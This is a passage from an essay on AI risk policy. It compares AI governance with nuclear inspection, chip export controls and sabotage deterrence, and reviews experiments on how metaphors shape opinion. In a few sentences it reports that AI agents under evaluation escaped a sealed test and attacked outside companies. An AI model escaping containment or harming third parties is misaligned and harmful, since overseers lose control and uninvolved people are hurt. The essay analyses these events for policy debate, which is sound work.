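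The argument looks weakest where it considers only the first failure. Suppose that a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, that the toll doubles each year, and that safety measures cut the yearly chance of a failure from one in two to one in four. The first failure then comes, on average, in the fourth year instead of the second. A failure in the fourth year would kill 80,000 people, compared with 20,000 in the second. If the first failure ended AI development for good, the safety measures would have done harm.

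But if companies carry on after each failure, the safety measures halve the expected deaths in every year, and therefore the total, however quickly the danger grows. There are fewer disasters, although the first is worse. These numbers are invented and leave out a failure that kills everyone, but they show that the argument depends heavily on what people do after the first failure.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and someone can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, yet nobody would call that a reason to let the villagers die. They accept this, but say AI may be different because the later disasters aren't certain. An early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent the later ones.

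One argument against safety measures requires small disasters to work as warnings. The events of 2026 give it only modest support. OpenAI changed its practices after July, but it had paused some of its training for only two weeks, and it later announced a more capable model. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would surely provoke a stronger reaction, but nobody knows whether that reaction would be strong enough to stop the development of more capable AI. Very few of the argument's readers could accept letting those people die in the hope that it would.

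Developers can also get an early warning in a less terrible way, by deliberately looking for failures in tests sealed off from the rest of the world. OpenAI's July evaluation was supposed to be such a test, but the agents got out.

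## Where the comparison with nuclear technology holds and fails

People who want governments to make AI companies take precautions usually cite the rules for nuclear technology rather than fire codes. Towns and countries write their own fire codes, but nuclear treaties and inspections cover most of the world. Nuclear technology can also power a city or destroy it, and some of the physicists who developed it worried early on about its effects, including whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

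Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, link the comparison's recent popularity to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when policymakers looked for an earlier technology that had raised both great hopes and the danger of mass destruction. Within months, AI leaders had listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war in their one-sentence statement. Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the agency that regulates American nuclear plants. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also cited the IAEA as a model when an interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer.

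### Forty-three attempts to learn from it

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that drew on nuclear history or theory to give advice about AI. She kept 43, excluding works that didn't engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. Most of the writers presumably thought the comparison worth making, so her review is a good guide to how researchers use it but can't show how often it misleads people.

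Hatz sorts works comparing AI with nuclear technology by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful new technology, security and strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, or safety regulation within one country. Works on regulation tend to be the most optimistic. Some propose that AI developers should have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear operators do, or carry insurance against a disaster.

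She finds that the comparison can be useful, for example by supplying concepts, even if AI doesn't closely resemble nuclear technology. Researchers who combined the theory of nuclear arms races with that of patent races found that investing in safety could increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. This resembles the worry about giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall.

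The comparison can also provide warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the secrecy around the first atomic bomb and found that Soviet spies had defeated it. He therefore advises against putting off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for it. Finally, the comparison can make it harder to dismiss the idea of handing the most dangerous AI work to an international body, since senior officials seriously discussed doing the same with nuclear work after 1945.

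Hatz is right that researchers can borrow a concept from nuclear technology even if AI doesn't closely resemble it, since they can check the concept against the facts about AI. A warning requires a closer resemblance, because a policy that failed for nuclear weapons will fail for AI only if the cause of the failure is present again. Ord's warning meets this condition fairly well, since AI companies also have secrets that rivals want to steal. Respect for an ambitious proposal is no evidence that it would work, and governments never adopted the most famous one.

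### What an inspector could count

The IAEA was founded in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its inspectors visit civil nuclear sites and compare the material there with the records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so if a plant can't account for that much, the missing plutonium may have gone into one.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that nuclear-style inspection cannot work for AI. Writing for Chatham House, a London think tank, they point out that bombs require special materials with unique signatures, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is essentially software, so inspectors can't find out whether a server holds a dangerous model by swabbing it.

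Training a frontier model requires a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. Inspectors could count its chips and measure its electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were training a superintelligence or recommending videos. Hatz cites a study by the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than checking compliance with nuclear treaties, provided governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

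Nuclear inspection took time to improve. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at a site they had been visiting regularly. They had missed it because they checked only what Iraq declared. The agency then began to collect dust samples routinely and to ask for access to more places. An AI inspectorate might also begin badly and get better, but it would have less time, because the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed much since 1945.

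### Fear was not enough

Afina and Lewis also say that governments agreed to nuclear controls because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger. In June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential and catastrophic risk. AI agents being tested have since attacked companies that had nothing to do with the tests, but the argument that AI could cause human extinction still rests on reasoning about future systems.

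RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The first attempt to control them failed less than two years after Hiroshima, when the memory was fresh. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

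Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. It rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949. The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other researchers also blame the plan's failure on growing hostility between the two countries, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

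Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by the end of 1964. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had expected that eight more countries, including China, might have them by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Of those eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built bombs, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

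One reason was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which most countries have since joined. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both preferred that nobody else acquire the bomb. The treaty took 23 years and still allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons.

If that explanation is right, a frightening AI accident might not be enough to produce a treaty. The leading countries would also have to think they would be better off under one. If the United States proposed freezing AI development while American companies were ahead, China would probably see the proposal much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan.

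### Chips in place of uranium

Software is hard for inspectors to monitor, so many researchers would rather control the hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, so that terrorists and hostile states can't obtain them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement; Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now heads AI at Meta.

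Uranium ore is fairly common, but very little of it is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. Countries need elaborate plants to separate it out, so governments can restrict the equipment those plants use. Advanced AI chips are also hard to make. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates their production, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

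An essay in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, disputes this parallel. It argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better programming can make up for weaker chips. The essay concludes that export controls can slow the technology's spread but not stop it.

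Nuclear controls also failed to stop the technology from spreading. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for uranium centrifuges from his job in the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan still didn't test a bomb until 1998, because building one takes more than designs. The essay is therefore right that controls mainly delay the spread of a technology, but the delay can be useful. Libya, for example, gave up its programme in 2003 before it had built a working weapon.

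Published models are a more serious difficulty, because chip controls work mainly at the training stage and come too late for weights that a developer has published and other people have copied. A country that gives away a nuclear bomb has one fewer, and the new owner can't duplicate it. Hatz reports that even leading advocates of controlling chips accept this limit on the comparison with uranium. Running a large model also takes chips, so controls could still limit how many copies someone runs at once, but a criminal looking for flaws in a hospital's software might need only one copy.

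Controls on chips also become less effective as engineers learn to train equally capable models with fewer of them. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model capable of designing a dangerous virus takes 100,000 chips today and half as many each year after that. In five years it would take about 3,000. A government that watched only for groups of 50,000 chips or more would catch the first such project and miss most of the later ones. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but nobody has found a comparable minimum for the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

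### Amodei, Huang and North Korea

In 2026 two chief executives argued publicly about whether selling AI chips is like selling nuclear weapons. President Trump had recently allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. At Davos in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "crazy" and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He argued that the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips. Nvidia, whose sales he was criticising, is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

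When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeated a version of Amodei's remark in an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then suggested that chips were like enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and later added, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." He also objected to the comparison at Stanford University, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family, but that he doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

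The Stanford argument is weak because hardly anyone in that billion owns an H200, let alone the many thousands needed to train a frontier model. A reader of Tom's Hardware answered that one processor is like 0.001% of a bomb factory. Amodei's version is also exaggerated. A nuclear weapon has one use and is ready to use on delivery, whereas buyers can use an H200 to design medicines and would need a great deal of skill and electricity to produce anything dangerous with it. Uranium is the better comparison because, like the chip, it is an ingredient.

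Huang's claim that China can make its own chips deserves more attention, because withholding something achieves little if the buyer can replace it. Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip had only a third to half the H200's performance. Huang replied that Chinese companies could use twice as many, and that China has plenty of electricity to run them. Patel answered that the founders of Chinese AI companies say they are short of computing power. He also asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in China and yet make no difference to what China can do. Huang said that customers take what is available when they have no better choice. This explains why they would buy from Huawei, but it also implies that they would be worse off without Nvidia's chips.

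Huang also worries that if China has to use its own chips, its popular free models will run best on them and other countries will buy Chinese hardware. Something similar happened with supercomputers, which may be a closer precedent than uranium. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India one of its most powerful Cray supercomputers, partly because such machines can help design nuclear weapons. India set up a programme to build its own, and in 1991 it produced the PARAM 8000. But it used British processors that nobody had thought to restrict, so the example doesn't show what India would have done without any foreign chips.

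Both men's companies would benefit from the policies they favor. Nvidia would sell more chips, and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors. Their underlying disagreement is about how much computing power China would lose without American chips and for how long, which people can estimate without the comparison to North Korea.

### Threatening to sabotage each other

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, borrows from nuclear strategy to propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the cold-war situation in which neither superpower could gain by attacking because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence first would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then use a cyberattack to corrupt the model's training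 and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every country expects this, the attempt looks pointless and none of them makes it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, concede that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from mutual assured destruction (MAD). MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop an AI project before it finished. They compare MAIM to American efforts to keep Iran from building a nuclear bomb, and say they use the parallel with MAD for teaching. They also argue that data centres are vulnerable because they are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily.

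Hendrycks and Khoja respond to several objections. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues point out that a country loses its project whether it stops or a rival destroys it, so it might decide to continue and risk an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack would still slow the country down, because it would have to spend money on protecting the project. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks that an AI that could improve itself without human help might become superintelligent within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take months to years according to most projections, and that countries could agree to act at an earlier stage.

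The history of attacks on nuclear programmes is less encouraging than they suggest. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq responded by starting a secret programme, which it pursued with more determination than before. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's programme but did not end it, and in June 2025 American bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites.

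None of those targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China and the United States both can, and a missile aimed at a data centre in either country could start the war that MAD is supposed to prevent. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Leaders might be just as reluctant to attack a data centre, and if nobody expects them to do it, the threat won't deter anyone.

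Hendrycks and Khoja would say that countries will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone names the situation. That is a fair reply, and it strengthens the case for their more modest recommendations, which are that governments discuss in advance what would alarm them and let one another check what is happening in large data centres. These measures would be useful even without threats of bombing.

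### War or winter

MAIM assumes that the danger would come from one decisive breakthrough. In *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack criticise this kind of all-or-nothing thinking, which they think encouraged some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race. They would rather compare AI to nuclear winter than to nuclear war.

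In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight, harvests would fail, and people would starve even in countries that were not bombed. A 2022 study estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, far more than the explosions would kill. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack expect AI to do harm through similar chains of events across whole societies. They say that disinformation, polarisation and fake images are already weakening democracy and people's shared sense of reality.

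The comparison fits these examples awkwardly, because a nuclear winter would begin with an unmistakable war, while trust can decline for years without anyone agreeing on the cause. Still, scientists did not describe nuclear winter in detail until 1983, nearly four decades after Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis write that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early on, but for most of that time nobody knew how most of the victims might die. People could be equally slow to recognise the worst effects of AI, even if they understand the technology fairly well.

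### One technology with many uses

Klyman and Piliero think the most important difference is that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use and AI doesn't. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to the level needed for a bomb, so inspectors know what to look for. An AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

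The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology isn't always clear. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But the line between harmless and dangerous uses is harder to draw for AI. People can use AI across most of the economy, so a rule aimed at its dangerous uses may also restrict many harmless ones.

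Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs and owned the materials. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. This makes control harder because companies profit from selling their technology widely. But it may also make control easier, because a government can fine a company or take away its licence, while the IAEA has no army to enforce its findings against a country.

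Klyman and Piliero expect AI to spread, so they would restrict what countries do with it. They cite a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships, without giving up any ships. They also cite a 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The second example is less encouraging, because American officials accused China of breaking that promise within a few years. Proving who broke into a computer is harder than seeing a warship sail too close.

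Rivals can also share safety technology. Klyman and Piliero say that the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, and each side was safer if the other had them. An American company might similarly want its Chinese competitors to have a reliable way to detect agents that break out of a test. However, Hatz notes that sharing more complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because doing so can reveal secrets about the system the technology protects.

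### What fear of nuclear power cost

Most people who compare AI to nuclear technology want more caution, but caution about nuclear power has also killed people. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Germany, which faces no comparable tsunami risk, shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and closed the last three in April 2023.

To study the effects of Germany's reactor closures, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that Germany had replaced the lost electricity mainly by burning more coal and importing power. In the version they published in 2022, they put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. In an earlier draft, they estimated about 1,100 extra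 deaths a year.

The cost in euros depends on the value the economists placed on each life, and the number of deaths depends on how harmful they assumed the pollution to be. They concluded in the draft that closing the reactors cost far more than it saved through fewer accidents and less nuclear waste, even with high estimates of those savings. Some good evidence therefore supports Robin Hanson's complaint that regulators have been too cautious about nuclear power, at least for Germany.

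The deaths that followed from closing reactors were easy to overlook because nobody could tell which patients with heart or lung disease would have lived if the reactors had stayed open. The harm from delaying AI could be just as hard to see, because families who lost someone before a treatment arrived would never know that the delay had made a difference.

Economists could estimate the cost of closing Germany's nuclear reactors because the country had run them for decades and the damage coal does to people's lungs was well known. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence or for the treatments it might discover. Even after the worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, governments could investigate what happened and build safer reactors. Their study is therefore a strong argument for counting the harm caution can do, but it can't show that caution would be a mistake if an AI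 failure could be irreparable.

Germany's mistake was closing nuclear power stations that were already working, which led to the extra deaths. Its decision not to build nuclear weapons didn't oblige it to burn more coal. A ban on superintelligence that left today's medical AI alone would be more like giving up nuclear weapons, while a halt to all advanced AI would be more like closing the reactors. However, a company might have to build much the same system to cure a disease as to take a large step towards superintelligence.

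## How danger comparisons affect opinion and policy

Opponents of nuclear power had been warning Germans about it since the 1970s, but in late 2010 the German parliament voted to keep the country's reactors running for an average of 12 years longer than planned. It reversed that decision within four months of the Fukushima accident. The reactors were about as safe as before and the arguments were much the same, but voters had now watched reactor buildings explode on television. The old warnings may still have mattered, since France, where the anti-nuclear movement was weaker, kept its reactors.

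Comparing AI to fire or a bomb might change what people think and what governments do. Researchers can test the effect on opinion by experiment, but they can't rerun history with different words to test the effect on policy. The evidence about opinion is therefore better, though a change in opinion doesn't always lead to a change in policy.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether a comparison can change people's judgement are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were identical. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who had read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more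 police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest of each group proposed reforms, such as better schools.

In a second experiment the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large (71% against 54%). Only 3% of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as the part of the report that had affected them most, while the great majority named the statistics. When the researchers moved the word to the last sentence, it no longer affected what people wanted to find out about Addison. They concluded that a metaphor shapes how people take in the information that follows it. If so, an article that opens by comparing AI to fire could influence readers who believe that only the facts persuaded them.

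Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tried to reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and couldn't. They followed up Thibodeau and Boroditsky's second paper on Addison, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which people chose from a list of measures instead of proposing their own. Steen and colleagues added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They also tried removing phrases elsewhere in the report that might have reinforced the metaphor, such as one about the city's weakened "defense systems".

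In four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States, describing crime as a beast or a virus made no difference to the measures people favoured. In the largest, the researchers scored each person's two favourite measures from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average was 1.05 among people who read that crime was a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a problem. Reading about crime had a much clearer effect than the metaphor. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before people read the report to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version they read.

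Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five measures differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that measure, the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues showed the expected effect, a gap of about five percentage points. Under the old classification, the same data combined with a new experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky showed the opposite effect, with the virus metaphor making people keener on enforcement. The finding is not very secure, because its direction depends on how researchers classify one ambiguous measure.

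Their last experiment is better evidence because it left that item out. They asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and school reform. Among those who had read about a beast, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who had read about a virus. The effect size, measured by Cohen's *w*, was 0.09, compared with about 0.18 in the first experiment of 2011. On this measure, 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points in the last experiment and the two metaphor groups by fewer than eight, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported in 2011 that the metaphor could matter more than party.

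A single word can probably shift a few people's judgement of a city they know nothing else about. It should have less influence on their opinions of AI, because people have heard a good deal about AI and many use it at work. The experiments also compared one frightening description with another, so they barely test whether calling AI a fire or a bomb makes people more afraid. They are more relevant to whether the two words lead people to prefer different policies.

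### Reading about dangerous AI

A direct test would be to describe the same AI system to one group as a fire, to another as a bomb and to a third in plain words, then ask all three groups what the government should do. Searches found no published experiment of this kind.

The nearest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). They mainly studied whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it in human terms, such as by saying that nobody knows how it "thinks". Most of their 815 American participants read ordinary explanatory articles, either with this language or with it edited out. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions.

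A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, including a passage that said AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. These readers did become more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times better the results fit a change of opinion than no change. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed readers' opinions about people losing control of AI, the fear behind many such warnings.

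These readers read the nuclear comparison alongside pages of argument and examples, so nobody can tell how much the comparison contributed. Hou and colleagues suspect that a text's substance matters more than its style. This fits the finding that people who read about rising crime wanted more enforcement regardless of what the report called crime.

Some less rigorous evidence suggests that incidents persuade people better than warnings do. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups that heard messages about the dangers of AI. The first script referred to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and listeners tended to treat the future dangers as conjecture. The second script replaced these references with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change made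 the message considerably more persuasive. The two rounds took place at different times, so the new script may not explain all of the difference, but the result is plausible because people can dismiss a famous person's prediction more easily than something that has already happened.

A long argument can also change opinions, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them, which suggests that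 the event had little to offer people who already knew the arguments. Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and people who attend such an event are not typical of the public.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the 111 AI experts surveyed fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which Bostrom uses to explain why an AI might seek its own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts more clearly, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. Similarly, experts who call AI a tool may have already concluded that it is controllable, without the word having influenced them.

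### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

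The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. There was a hint of this in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

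This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't settle whether discussing extinction takes up time that legislators and researchers would otherwise spend on present harms. A senator could worry equally about deepfakes and extinction but have time to hold a hearing on only one of them.

Messages about AI can affect people's views on policy as well as their worries. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that positive messages about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The messages made claims about what AI does, so this result is also evidence about the effects of such claims more than about the effects of comparisons.

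### What the public compares AI to

Few Americans seem to think of AI as a fire or a bomb when they choose their own comparison. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and sorted the answers into 20 groups. None of the groups was fire or a weapon. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Animals made up 2%, including a tame wolf that one person called cool but potentially dangerous.

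Cheng and colleagues quote one answer that mentions fire. It compares AI to giving a caveman an object that makes fires and wheels before he has had a chance to learn to make them himself. The respondent feared that AI would make everyone lazier and less capable, not that it would injure anyone.

The comparisons became friendlier over the period. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score each answer, and found that the share treating AI as human-like rose by 34% and the average warmth attributed to AI rose by 41%. But they asked people how AI works, and a question about its dangers would probably have produced more threatening comparisons, such as wolves. All the answers also date from well before the incidents of 2026.

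Optimistic comparisons haven't won the public over either. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 32% of American voters agreed and 31% disagreed with a statement by Marc Andreessen that put AI at least on a par with electricity and microchips. But the statement also called AI's development a moral obligation, so some people who disagreed may not have objected to the comparison.

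Many people worry about how AI will affect their own area and their own jobs. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them. Among those with jobs, 41% were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. A politician could appeal to these voters without comparing AI to fire.

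### How a comparison suggests a remedy

Comparisons may matter more to people who write policy, because a familiar danger usually comes with familiar institutions. If AI is like fire, governments need safety codes, inspectors and rules that require accidents to be reported. If it is like a nuclear bomb, they need treaties and secrecy. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated all information about the design of atomic weapons as secret by default, including ideas that private citizens thought of for themselves. If AI is like an ordinary consumer product, the people it harms should be able to sue the manufacturer.

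These remedies can conflict. Fire codes improve when investigators publish what went wrong, but secrecy keeps outsiders from learning those lessons. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe a police force that withheld information about a serial rapist while it set traps for him, although some of that information could have helped people protect themselves. He attacked 11 girls in 15 months. The criminologist George Kelling blamed the officers' view of themselves as hunters, but this is only one reading, since police have other reasons for keeping evidence quiet. AI companies face a similar choice when they find that a model can break into other people's computers, because publishing the details warns possible victims but also teaches possible attackers.

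Liability already applies to some AI products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product-liability claim against the makers of a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he died by suicide. The makers argued that their app wasn't a product, so the legal dispute was partly about whether to treat it as one. The European Union passed a directive in 2024 that treats software, including AI, as a product, and gave its members until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Liability works best when the victims survive to sue and the company can afford to pay, so it offers little protection against an irreparable failure.

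Calling AI development a "race", another common comparison, directs attention away from safety. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that the word emphasises speed and can lead to policies that favour quick wins. This seems right about what the word implies. It is harder to show that the word causes the policies, since companies and countries that really are competing will call it a race.

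People also choose comparisons to suit the remedies they already want. LeCun, who opposed early regulation, compared AI to the turbojet, while Amodei, who opposed chip sales to China, compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that the share of Americans in prison has more than quadrupled since Ronald Reagan's "war on drugs", which brought longer sentences. That share had already been rising since the early 1970s, before Reagan took office, so the language of war may have helped to justify a policy that was already under way.

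### From one sentence to a summit

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company stopped. The extinction statement, published two months later, made no such demand. It mentioned pandemics and nuclear war without saying that AI was dangerous in the same way as either. People could sign it whether they wanted treaties, licences or just more money for research. This probably helped persuade the heads of companies that had ignored the earlier letter to sign.

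According to Price, the subject soon reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual speech to the parliament, a clear case of campaigners' words reaching a government leader. Although the statement mentioned nuclear war, she went on to propose an expert panel like the United Nations' panel on climate change rather than a remedy modeled on nuclear arms control.

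Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety eight days after the statement appeared. His government had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement. He also wanted Britain to become a centre for the industry and its regulation. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably did more than the statement to prompt all this, because ministers could try them for themselves. But the statement was well timed, and it gave officials respectable language for a fear that had previously sounded like science fiction.

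The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but it helped to establish an international scientific report, which Bengio chaired. Britain also set up a public institute that still tests new models.

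Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that Biden could use without waiting for Congress. That is a simpler explanation for the choice of law than the influence of comparisons with weapons.

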